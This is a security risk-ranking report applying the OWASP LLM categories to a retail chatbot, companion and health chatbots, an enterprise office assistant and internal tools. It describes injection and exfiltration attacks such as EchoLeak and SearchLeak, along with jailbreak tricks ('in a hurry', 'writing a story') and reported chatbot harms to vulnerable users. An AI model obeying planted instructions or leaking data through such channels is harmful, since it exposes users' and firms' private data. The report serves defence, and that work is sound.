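The retailer chatbot answers customers' questions from the help site and looks up their orders, but it can't change anything. The evidence supports ranking Misinformation (LLM07) as its biggest risk, followed by Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02). Unbounded Consumption (LLM06) should come third, ahead of Prompt Injection (LLM01), until the retailer limits how much a visitor can make it spend.

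The table ranks all the risks for this chatbot. The order is not OWASP's, and it assumes that the retailer has tested the code that limits the look-up tool to the logged-in customer's orders, that only staff can edit the help pages, and that nothing limits spending on the model. Until the retailer has tested that code, Disclosure comes first. The ranking counts customers' losses as well as the retailer's. Damage from an injection counts under Prompt Injection only if no other category includes it, so a leak caused by an injection counts under Disclosure.

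| Place (OWASP's place) | Category | Access | Likelihood | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (7) | Misinformation | Any customer who asks can get a wrong answer | High | Small for each customer, large in total |
| 2 (2) | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Chat logs and order records | Low to medium | Large and hard to undo |
| 3 (6) | Unbounded Consumption | Any visitor can send costly requests | Medium | Thousands of pounds a night |
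| 4 (1) | Prompt Injection | Any visitor can write to the model | High | Small, such as an embarrassing screenshot |
| 5 (4) | Supply Chain | Suppliers may hold customers' data | Low | Large |
| 6 (10) | Improper Output Handling | Replies appear in customers' and staff's browsers | Low | Large if a script reaches a staff account |
| 7 (5) | Data and Model Poisoning | Only staff and suppliers can change the help pages or the model | Low | Wrong answers for many customers |
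| 8 (8) | Hidden Context Exposure | Any visitor may extract the system prompt | High | Very small, because it holds no secrets |
| 9 (9) | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | The index holds only public help pages | Low | Very small |
| 10 (3) | Excessive Agency | No tool changes anything | Very low | Very small |

The likelihoods and losses are judgements, and the categories in fifth to seventh place are close enough to swap.

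### Wrong answers about returns

Misinformation ranks first because it can affect any customer who asks a question, even if nobody attacks the chatbot. How often it happens depends on the subject and the model. Some of the best recent evidence comes from researchers who have checked large numbers of answers about elections.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search results. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the researchers copied questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have led a voter to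 miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. These errors, which no attacker caused, belong under OWASP's Misinformation risk.

Accuracy depended more on the service than on the question. In a test that McQue (2026) covered for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. IFPG said it had compared that interface with the website and got similar results.

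Other tests have found very different error rates. IFPG found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all its election questions, including those about candidates. Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports rates as high as 48% in a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides. The tasks differed between tests, and a long guide has more room for mistakes than a short answer. None of these figures is a good estimate for a shop.

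The retailer's chatbot should do better, because it answers from a few pages that the retailer controls. The retailer should still test it, and count harmful mistakes separately from harmless ones, because only about four in ten of the wrong voting answers in the IFPG results could have misled a voter (5.9 ÷ 13.9). It should also test every language its customers use. The AI services refused, failed or gave no answer for 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

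If 100,000 customers a year ask about returns and 2% of them lose £60 because of the answer, they lose £120,000 in total, the figure in the earlier example. At 0.5%, they would lose £30,000, less than the £40,000 a year that overnight abuse of the model costs in the same example, so misinformation would no longer rank first. The retailer can check a large sample of answers to see which rate is closer. In 200 answers, it should expect four costly mistakes at the higher rate and one at the lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 2,000 answers, it should expect 40 at the higher rate and 10 at the lower.

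### Chat logs and applicants' records

The look-up tool gives the model one customer's orders at a time, but the chat logs contain everything customers have typed. Several recent exposures involved stored chats, and none required anyone to manipulate a model.

In October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews reported that 302.ai, an AI service, had left a storage area open to the internet. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes that it also contained business documents. Some of the files were support logs about sex dolls, so even a shop's customer-service chats can be very private. Nobody has confirmed that anyone with bad intentions found the storage area.

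Two exposures in 2025 had other causes. In June, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into McHire, the chatbot system that many McDonald's restaurants use to screen job applicants, by typing 123456 as both the username and the password for an administrator's account. They could then read other applicants' chats by changing a number in a web request. The system held up to 64 million records. In August, Forbes reported that Google's search engine had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Users had pressed a share button that put each chat on a public web page.

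All three cases belong under Sensitive Information Disclosure, but the causes were ordinary faults in storage, passwords and web design, so filtering the models' answers would not have prevented any of them. Carroll and Curry acted as attackers would, but did so to get the fault fixed. The other two exposures required no attack.

The retailer can reduce this risk by keeping less data. If it deletes chats after 30 days instead of two years, a leak will expose about one twenty-fourth as many chats. It should also check who can open the logs, including any outside company that stores or analyses them.

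These cases don't show how likely a leak is in a given year, because nobody knows how many services store their logs safely. Disclosure ranks second mainly because the loss is hard to reverse. The retailer can refund a customer who got a wrong answer, but it can't undo the disclosure of an address to a stranger. Lambros and Wilson also consider disclosure's high position one of the safest to act on, because the vote and the incident records both support it.

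### What an expensive request costs

Some people who run up the retailer's model bill may only want to use a good model for free in their own work, not to harm the retailer.

The size of the risk depends on how much an expensive request costs and how many someone can send. *Understanding and Protecting Against LLM10*, a guide from the security testing company StackHawk that uses the 2025 numbering, puts the price of a 200,000-token request at $4 to $20 on models that are now old. StackHawk warns that 500 such requests could cost tens of thousands of dollars, but at those prices they would cost $2,000 to $10,000.

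Prices change quickly, so the following example uses invented ones: £2 per million tokens of input and £10 per million tokens of output.

- **An ordinary question** uses 3,000 tokens of input and 300 of output. It costs £0.006 + £0.003 = £0.009.
- **An abusive request** contains a very long text and asks for a very long reply. Each call to the model uses 100,000 tokens of input and 10,000 of output, which costs £0.20 + £0.10 = £0.30. If the application calls the model four times before it answers, the request costs £1.20.

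At 20 abusive requests a minute, the retailer pays £24 a minute, or £1,440 an hour. The table compares two ways to limit the loss. The length limit keeps each request to one model call with 5,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, which costs £0.015.

| | No limits | Spending cap of £200 a day | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each abusive request | £1.20 | £1.20 | £0.015 |
| Cost of an eight-hour night | £11,520 | £200 | £144 |
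| Effect on customers | None | No chatbot until the cap resets | None |

Without limits, three or four such nights a year would account for the £40,000 in the earlier example. A retailer that checked only its monthly bill could lose £500,000 in about two weeks.

The cap prevents a ruinous bill, but an attacker can reach it in just over eight minutes and leave customers without a chatbot for the rest of the day. The length limit cuts the retailer's cost from abuse by a factor of 80 and keeps the chatbot running, so it is the better first measure, with the cap as a backup if someone gets around it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP also recommends a quota for each source of requests, which helps against one persistent visitor but less against someone who uses hundreds of internet addresses.

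With the length limit, the yearly cost of the same abuse falls from £40,000 to £500. Unbounded Consumption then drops to about sixth place, and Prompt Injection moves up to third.

### Whether prompt injection should still come first

The case for keeping Prompt Injection first is that it can cause many of the other failures, so it seems sensible to fix it before them. OWASP, as quoted by Invicti, also says the risk exists "everywhere a model reads untrusted input".

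Models can also stop following their rules under very little pressure. NPR asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for in New York, and all five declined at first. NPR got past most of the refusals by telling the chatbots that the user was in a hurry, Bot Mutiny reports. Four of the five then listed candidates who matched the user's views. Anthropic said that Claude's lists only responded to the criteria in the prompts. If the lists did break the companies' rules, this was a mild form of Prompt Injection by a journalist. A retailer can't rely on an instruction such as "never promise a refund above £50" to stop a determined customer.

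An attacker gains little from controlling a chatbot that has no private data and no power to act. The museum's chatbot fits that description, and the retailer's comes close because each visitor can retrieve only their own orders. Even if every injection succeeded, a visitor could do little more than read the refund rules, use the model for free or post an offensive answer online. In December 2023, a visitor deliberately used Prompt Injection to get a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a Chevrolet for $1 and call the offer legally binding. The dealer did not sell the car at that price, and the main result was embarrassment.

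Stopping every prompt injection wouldn't reduce the retailer's largest loss either, because that loss comes from wrong answers about returns given to customers who haven't attacked anything. This is the strongest reason to rank Misinformation first.

The reply depends on the chatbot's limits working as intended. In July 2026, the security company Rein Security reported that its researchers had found a chain of vulnerabilities in a major retailer's AI shopping assistant that could let attackers bypass its security controls, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026). The case shows that a retailer can be wrong about what its assistant allows, but not how often this happens.

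The retailer can spend less on preventing prompt injections, but it should still test them early because they are a good way to check the chatbot's limits. If a tester retrieves another customer's order details, the retailer should fix that before anything else. Prompt Injection would move up the ranking, probably to second place, if the retailer let the chatbot search customer reviews. A stranger could then plant an instruction in a review that makes the chatbot give other customers a fake support number.

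### Suppliers, scripts and the lowest places

A breach at a supplier can expose the same records that a retailer has protected in its own code. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers grab dm shoppers' personal data through Bazaarvoice breach* that attackers breached Bazaarvoice, which provides product reviews, exposing the names, email addresses and order details of customers of two retailers, dm and Noel Leeming. The breach did not involve a language model, but a chatbot supplier with access to order records could suffer the same kind of attack. Retailers can reduce this Supply Chain risk by sending suppliers only the data they need.

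Improper Output Handling ranks just below it because the closest example is a demonstration. In August 2025, Cybernews researchers showed that one message could make Lenovo's customer-service chatbot write a reply containing hidden code. If a staff member opened the chat, the code could send an attacker the data that kept them logged in. The attack began with Prompt Injection, but checking the reply before displaying it would have stopped the theft. The retailer's staff may read chats in a similar way, so the retailer needs to clean the text in its staff tools as well as on its public site.

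The lowest rankings hold only if the chatbot stays simple. Excessive Agency, third on OWASP's list, is tenth here only because none of the chatbot's tools can change anything. If the retailer lets the chatbot issue refunds, a misunderstanding or a prompt injection can directly cost the retailer money, and Excessive Agency should move into the top three.

### Companion and health chatbots

A companion chatbot usually has no order records or tools, but its users may be far more vulnerable than a retailer's customers. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the study can't show whether loneliness leads people to AI or AI makes them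 lonelier.

*Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports a similar figure from a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. More than a third of the adolescents and young adults surveyed had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives. These surveys show how many people could be affected, but not how many are harmed.

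Even a rare failure can harm many people when a service is large. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the same share applied to a companion service with a million weekly users, 1,500 of them would have such a conversation each week, and a safeguard that worked for 99% of them would fail the other 15.

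Several families have sued chatbot companies over deaths. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with its chatbots. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed in May 2025, and Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that he got past its safeguards by saying he was writing a story. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that he broke its terms of use by getting around those safeguards.

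In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, €5 million, partly because the app did not check users' ages. That September, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children.

No outside attacker took part in the events behind either lawsuit, and the central harm in both is of a kind that OWASP's list leaves out. The story allegedly used to get past the safeguards in the Raine case meets OWASP's definition of Prompt Injection, but the person who used it was also the person the safeguards were meant to protect. Unlike the retailer, a companion company can't disregard a user who manipulates its chatbot and sees something unpleasant.

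Health chatbots can also do harm without giving false information. In 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association took down its chatbot, Tessa, after a user reported that it had recommended counting calories and losing weight. Such advice may be sound for some people but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Again, no attacker was involved, and better sources would not necessarily have fixed the problem, because the chatbot needed to take account of who was asking.

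The operator of a companion chatbot should add a row for harm to vulnerable users and rank it above all ten OWASP categories. The operator of a health chatbot should rank that row equal to Misinformation, because a false statement about a medicine can injure someone just as badly. The table ranks only the ten categories, for a companion chatbot that remembers past conversations and a health chatbot that answers from a library of medical pages. Neither chatbot has tools or access to medical records.

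| Place | Companion chatbot | Health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) | Misinformation (LLM07) |
| 2 | Prompt Injection (LLM01) | Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) |
| 3 | Misinformation (LLM07) | Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05) |
| 4 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09) | Prompt Injection (LLM01) |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05) | Supply Chain (LLM04) |
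| 6 | Supply Chain (LLM04) | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09) |
| 7 | Unbounded Consumption (LLM06) | Unbounded Consumption (LLM06) |
| 8 | Improper Output Handling (LLM10) | Improper Output Handling (LLM10) |
| 9 | Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08) | Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08) |
| 10 | Excessive Agency (LLM03) | Excessive Agency (LLM03) |

Sensitive Information Disclosure ranks first for the companion chatbot because its logs may contain things that users have told nobody else. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses rank higher for the companion than for the retailer because the companion may use similarity search to retrieve old conversations. If the search fails to separate users, one user's secrets can appear in another's chat. Data and Model Poisoning ranks third for the health chatbot because one altered page about a medicine could cause the chatbot to give every patient the same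 wrong dose.

Unbounded Consumption ranks low for both chatbots, but its controls need less care in the retailer's chatbot than in the other. A spending cap that interrupts a refund question is an inconvenience, while one that cuts off someone in a crisis could contribute to the harm the operator most needs to prevent. The second chatbot should therefore still be able to show emergency contacts after it reaches its cap.

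Tests also have to resemble real use. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A company that tests its companion chatbot only on single messages could therefore miss failures that appear after weeks of chatting.

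## Enterprise applications

The office assistant reads the mail and documents of many firms and can send messages in an employee's name. The evidence supports ranking Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) as its biggest risk, narrowly ahead of Prompt Injection (LLM01), with Excessive Agency (LLM03) third. OWASP has the same top three but puts Prompt Injection first. Improper Output Handling (LLM10) and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09) move further, rising from tenth and ninth in OWASP's list to fourth and fifth.

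The ranking below is this report's, not OWASP's, and it takes everyone's losses into account. It assumes that all the firms share one search index and that the supplier has tested the code that limits employees' searches to their own firm's data. It also assumes that the chat window loads images from outside addresses and that most firms let the assistant send messages without approval.

This ranking orders the categories by how much loss the supplier and its customers would prevent by fixing only that weakness. It does not put each loss in a single row, as the retailer's ranking did, because one attack on the office assistant can involve four categories. For Disclosure, the fix is to limit the data the assistant can reach.

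| Place (OWASP's place) | Category | Main reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2) | Sensitive Information Disclosure | The assistant can find anything an employee can open, and the supplier stores every firm's data |
| 2 (1) | Prompt Injection | Anyone who can email an employee can get text into the model's input |
| 3 (3) | Excessive Agency | Nobody can recall a message once the assistant has sent it |
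| 4 (10) | Improper Output Handling | The chat window can send data out while loading an image |
| 5 (9) | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | One flaw in the shared index could expose every firm |
| 6 (4) | Supply Chain | A compromised component could reach every firm's mail, but this is unlikely |
| 7 (7) | Misinformation | Wrong summaries are common, but employees can check the original |
| 8 (5) | Data and Model Poisoning | An outsider can alter shared documents, usually at one firm only |
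| 9 (8) | Hidden Context Exposure | The hidden text helps attackers a little but holds no secrets |
| 10 (6) | Unbounded Consumption | The supplier knows its users and limits each firm's spending |

The fourth and fifth places are close enough to swap, as are the sixth and seventh.

### Private data, outsiders' text and a way out

The office assistant has all three parts of the "lethal trifecta" for data theft: access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. Willison (2025) wrote in June that data theft attacks of this kind had already worked on a dozen products.

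Firms buy business assistants to read their files and incoming mail, so these assistants have access to private data and exposure to untrusted content by design. A firm could stop its assistant from reading outside mail, but the assistant would then miss half of most conversations with clients. Blocking the ways the assistant can send data out is usually less disruptive, but finding them all is difficult because some don't look like ways to send anything.

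### Two flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot

By mid-2024, more than 10,000 businesses were using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for email and office documents. In January 2025, Aim Security privately told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot, later named EchoLeak, that let a stranger steal a firm's data by sending one email. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) trace how several safeguards failed in turn.

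The email's instructions read like ordinary business text, so the prompt injection filter missed them. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the search retrieved the email along with the firm's own documents. Copilot wrote an answer with an image link whose address contained confidential data, and a second filter failed to remove the link. The chat window tried to load the image automatically. Microsoft allowed images only from approved addresses, but an approved Microsoft service forwarded the request to the attacker.

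In 2026, the security company Varonis found a similar flaw in Copilot's search feature. The attack, called SearchLeak, delivered the attacker's text in a link to a real Microsoft address, so a firm that had blocked outside email could still have lost data. Collab365's *SearchLeak pushes Copilot permission cleanup up the list* reports that the data again left through a request for an image.

| | EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) |
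|---|---|---|
| Made public | 11 June 2025 | 15 June 2026 |
| What an attacker could get | Emails and files the employee could open | Emails, calendar entries, files and security codes |
| What the employee had to do | Use Copilot as usual | Click a link |
| CVSS score | 9.3 | 6.5 or 7.5 |
| Known harm to customers | None | None |
| Fix | Microsoft changed its servers in May 2025 | Microsoft changed its servers in early June 2026 |

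The scores are a poor guide to the possible loss. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives EchoLeak a score of 9.3, far above SearchLeak, although the two exposed much the same kinds of data. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that SearchLeak has two scores because Microsoft counted the employee's click as a mitigating factor, while the US National Vulnerability Database listed the attack as needing no interaction. Microsoft still labelled the flaw critical. A firm that treats only scores of 7 or more as urgent would have considered SearchLeak urgent under one score but not the other.

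Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but the only people known to have used it are the researchers who found it. ThreatCluster reports no observed attacks using SearchLeak. Victims would have had trouble noticing an attack, since with EchoLeak they would have seen a broken image at most. Microsoft was better placed to find misuse because one of its services relayed the requests.

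Reddy and Gujral also match each step to OWASP's 2023 list. In the 2026 list, the main categories correspond to Prompt Injection, Excessive Agency, Improper Output Handling and Sensitive Information Disclosure, the top four in the ranking above. The Excessive Agency label is debatable, since no tool took a damaging action. They apply it because Copilot brought an untrusted email into an internal search.

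Other companies' products have had similar flaws. OWASP's roundup of exploits from 1 January to 11 April 2026 includes GrafanaGhost, in which an indirect injection made it possible to extract data through the AI features of Grafana, a monitoring product, according to Claw Times. It adds that researchers disclosed flaws in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce soon after that period ended. In its next roundup, OWASP advised defenders to restrict tools and credentials, track where input came from, and monitor what agents do.

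### Leaks that needed no attack

Disclosure ranks above Prompt Injection mainly because ordinary faults have exposed real customers' data, while the known injection attacks on these assistants were demonstrations.

In January 2026, Microsoft detected a bug that let Copilot summarise emails marked confidential, even at firms that had set rules to prevent it. Willing (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, reports that the bug affected messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Employees could probably open most of those messages anyway, so few people may have learned anything new from it. But a law firm that had promised to keep a client's emails away from AI would have unknowingly broken that promise. TechInformed quotes a warning that a confidential label "doesn't always mean the AI will follow that instruction."

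In 2025, the work-management company Asana released a connector for AI tools with a fault that let some customers see other customers' project details, discussions and files. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* says that the fault lasted about a month before Asana found it on 4 June and began notifying the organisations affected. Adversa AI, a security company, says that about 1,000 organisations were affected and reports no evidence that anyone exploited the fault.

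In August 2026, a researcher reported that users of tl;dv, a service that records and summarises meetings, could read more than 180,000 meeting records from other organisations. TIMEWELL notes that only one of the ten containers in tl;dv's database lacked the right protection. A supplier that tests only a sample of its data stores could easily miss such a fault.

There are good arguments for ranking a different risk first. An injection attack on this assistant was rated Critical under the Risk Rating Methodology, and one successful attack by email could do more damage than an obscure bug does in months. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted by OWASP, argues for starting with Excessive Agency because it is where expert judgement and the incident record "agree most clearly". Lambros and Wilson say that judgement and the record agree on the position of Disclosure. Such agreement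 shows how confident OWASP can be about a risk's place on a general list, but it doesn't measure how much one supplier would lose.

Bargury advises limiting what a fooled agent can reach. This supports ranking Disclosure first, because such limits reduce the loss whether the cause is an injection, a mistaken message or an ordinary bug.

### Why a shared index raises Vector and Embedding Weaknesses

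A similarity search does not by itself check who may read a passage. If an employee asks about merger plans and another firm's document is the closest match, a search without a permission check will return that document.

*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) measured how often a tenant's questions retrieve another tenant's documents. The test used three artificial tenants with 100 documents each, on overlapping topics, and 300 questions from one tenant about another's documents. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of the questions returned at least one passage the user should not have seen, while none did with the check.

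Between 62% and 80% of the 90 prompt injections tested retrieved another tenant's data without the check, and none did with it, because the forbidden passages never reached the model. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took several seconds to answer.

The high failure rates show how a search behaves by default. Real products may leak less often, because a competent supplier would include some check, but the rates show that the separation between firms depends entirely on that check. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses should rank first until the office assistant's supplier has tested the check on every route into the index.

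The supplier also has to apply the check at the right time. Some databases search everyone's passages first and remove the forbidden ones afterwards. In a large index, other firms' passages can fill the results, leaving little or nothing after filtering. Arceo and Narsing found that a database of this type retrieved 100% of the right passages from an index of 100, 10% from 1,000 and 0.2% from 50,000. No data leaked, but an assistant that can't find the right document may give a wrong answer. Databases that apply the filter during the search avoid this problem.

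A separate index for each tenant is safer still, but Arceo and Narsing note that duplicating the whole system for every tenant makes costs rise with the number of tenants. Sharing can also leak information in subtler ways. For example, search times can hint at another tenant's documents. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers recovered large parts of other users' queries from a shared service without exploiting an obvious bug. It suggests separate vector stores and caches for each tenant. Arceo and Narsing excluded timing and cache attacks, so their zero result does not cover them.

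These results justify ranking this risk well above ninth, a position that came only from the practitioners' vote. They don't justify ranking it in the top three once the supplier has tested its checks. The Asana and tl;dv faults were in a connector and an ordinary database, so they are evidence about tenant separation in general, not about vector stores. An attacker also usually needs an account with the supplier to exploit the shared index, whereas anyone can send an email.

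### Why automatic image loading raises Improper Output Handling

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* compares passing on unchecked LLM output to giving users indirect access to extra functions. In EchoLeak, an outsider gained this kind of access to the web request for an image.

EchoLeak extracted data through Copilot even though, according to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot could not send emails by itself. Asking employees to approve outgoing messages would therefore not have stopped it. A permission check between tenants would also have failed, because the stolen data belonged to the employee's own firm.

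OWASP ranks the category tenth, which is weak evidence against moving it up. Invicti attributes its fall from fifth place to the growing urgency of other risks, and Lambros and Wilson found no reliable order among the last four categories.

The supplier can fix the problem fairly easily by refusing to load any image whose address the model wrote. A list of approved addresses is weaker protection, as the relay through Microsoft's own service showed. Once testers confirm that images, links and previews can't carry data out, Improper Output Handling can drop to about eighth place. It should not come last, because a reply could still contain a script that runs in the employee's browser.

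### The supplier's order and the customer's order

The supplier and its customers use the same assistant but can lose different amounts from the same failure. In a hypothetical case, the supplier has 2,000 customer firms and must by contract pay each one up to £20,000 for a leak the supplier causes.

| | Flaw in the shared search | Over-shared folder at one firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each year | 1% | 10% |
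| Loss to each affected firm | £50,000 | £40,000 |
| Amount the supplier pays | £20,000 to each of 2,000 firms | Nothing |
| Supplier's average yearly loss | £400,000 | £0 |
| One firm's average yearly loss | £300 | £4,000 |

The supplier would have to pay £40 million in the year the search flaw exposed everyone, and many of its customers might leave at the same time. For a single firm, the over-shared folder costs 13 times as much on average as the search flaw. If the supplier went bankrupt and paid nothing, the firm's average loss from the search flaw would rise only to £500.

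The two should therefore start with different fixes:

| Place | Supplier | Customer firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disclosure: check tenant separation in every database, log and connector | Disclosure: close folders that too many employees can open |
| 2 | Prompt Injection: one method may work against every firm | Excessive Agency: require approval for messages to outsiders |
| 3 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses: test the shared index | Prompt Injection: limit which outside mail the assistant reads |
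| 4 | Improper Output Handling: block outside images | Misinformation: tell employees which summaries to check |
| 5 | Supply Chain: check components that handle every firm's data | Improper Output Handling: ask the supplier for test results |

The customer's first task is usually to clean up old file permissions. Collab365 describes over-shared libraries, abandoned project sites and forgotten external links that went unnoticed until someone searched for them. An assistant runs searches for every employee, so one who asks about pay may receive a spreadsheet that has been open to the whole company for years. Permissions also determine how much data a flaw like SearchLeak can expose, so the customer can limit what an attacker could steal by tightening them, even though it can't repair the flaw.

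Keeping each firm's data separate does not stop departments within a firm from seeing each other's records. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports such a fault in a memory service shared by several AI agents. The service checked only which tenant an agent belonged to, so an agent could read another group's records even when its trust level should have prevented it. The developers fixed this on 31 May 2026, and all 36 repeat attempts then failed. A customer should test its office assistant in the same way, by logging in as a junior employee and asking for board papers.

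*SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy risks in retrieval systems, warns that weak permission settings in vector stores can also expose stored passages to people who aren't authorized to see them. It recommends removing sensitive details before indexing and restricting access by role.

The customer also has duties it can't meet without information from the supplier. Under the GDPR, a supplier that handles personal data for a customer must tell the customer about a breach without undue delay. The customer then normally has 72 hours to notify its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Its contracts with its own clients may set shorter deadlines than the law does. The customer can't say whose data leaked if the supplier's logs don't show which documents the assistant retrieved. The contract with the supplier should therefore state how quickly the supplier will report a breach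 and which records it will provide.

Suppliers and customers can also disagree about when to disclose a vulnerability. Microsoft knew about EchoLeak for about four months before it finished the fix, and the public learned of it a month later. Earlier publication would have helped attackers, but the delay kept firms from deciding for themselves whether to switch Copilot off.

### Read-only assistants and lending

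The order changes if the assistant can't send messages. It also changes if the assistant can send messages but a lender uses it to summarise applicants' files for a loan officer, who decides who gets a loan.

| Place | Office assistant as described | Read-only assistant | Assistant at a lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disclosure (LLM02) | Disclosure (LLM02) | Disclosure (LLM02) |
| 2 | Prompt Injection (LLM01) | Prompt Injection (LLM01) | Misinformation (LLM07) |
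| 3 | Excessive Agency (LLM03) | Improper Output Handling (LLM10) | Prompt Injection (LLM01) |
| 4 | Improper Output Handling (LLM10) | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09) | Excessive Agency (LLM03) |
| 5 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09) | Supply Chain (LLM04) | Improper Output Handling (LLM10) |

Making the assistant read-only moves Excessive Agency from third place to last. Prompt Injection stays second because the chat window can still send data out, for example by loading outside images. If the supplier also blocks those images and testers find no other way to send data out, a stranger can no longer steal files by sending an email. Prompt Injection then falls to about fourth, below Vector and Embedding Weaknesses and Supply Chain. It remains a concern because a hidden instruction can still put false bank details in a summary.

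If a lender's assistant summarizes a home loan application and includes a missed payment that belongs to another applicant, the loan officer may refuse the loan. The applicant could lose a home and may never see the mistake. SC Media says OWASP's guidance links misinformation to poor human decisions. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people refused credit to specific reasons, so the lender's legally required explanation could also be false. Lenders in the European Union will also have to meet the AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems.

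Misinformation ranks above Prompt Injection here because it can affect every applicant, while only a dishonest one would plant an instruction. Some will have a strong motive to try, and applicants supply many of the documents the assistant reads. An applicant could hide a sentence in a bank statement instructing the assistant to describe an irregular income as stable. Blocking images and requiring approval for messages would not prevent this attack, because it doesn't depend on sending data out. The loan officer would have to check the income against the original figures.

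The lender should also add a separate row for discrimination and rank it alongside Misinformation. An assistant could describe every applicant accurately but mention career breaks only when the applicant is a woman. The lender could check for that pattern by submitting pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the summaries.

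## Internal tools

Many companies treat an internal tool as low risk because only their own staff use it. The argument behind that belief has five premises:

1. Only employees can reach the tool.
2. Employees don't want to harm the company, which can discipline anyone who does.
3. Employees supply everything the tool reads, so an attacker can't influence it.
4. The tool shows employees only what they may already see, and does only what they may already do.
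5. No customer sees the tool, so its failures stay inside the company.

A company could reasonably leave its internal tools until last if all five premises were true, but four of them are often false. The other, about employees' intentions, is usually true, yet the best-documented damage from coding agents was accidental.

### Where the argument fails

A company may unintentionally expose a tool on its own server to the internet. Langflow, a program that companies install to build LLM applications, had a flaw that let anyone who could reach the server run code on it without logging in. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers were exploiting. In March 2026, the security company Sysdig saw attacks on another Langflow flaw within about 20 hours of its publication, so patching internal servers once a month would have been too slow.

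Serious flaws are common in this kind of software. Shifat and colleagues collected 295 GitHub advisories that mention LLM components, published between January 2025 and January 2026. About two-thirds were rated high or critical, and about a fifth had no fix at the time. In the sample they labelled by hand, the most frequent faults under Supply Chain were command injection (nine cases) and missing login checks on important functions (six). These figures count flaws, so they don't show how many company servers attackers have entered.

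Even when only employees use an internal tool, it usually reads some text they didn't write. A staff search assistant may index suppliers' contracts and job applicants' CVs, and a coding agent reads bug reports and other people's packages. In February 2026, the security company Check Point published details of flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that Anthropic had already fixed. Settings files in a stranger's repository could run commands, or send the programmer's access key to an attacker, before the programmer had agreed to trust the repository, so an employee could have triggered an attack without meaning to, just by starting work.

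The assumption about permissions fails in two ways. Some tools act with the rights of the employee using them, which may include access left over from earlier roles. Others use a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. A search assistant's service account may need to read every document to build the index, so if the application's permission check fails, any employee using the assistant can read whatever the account can.

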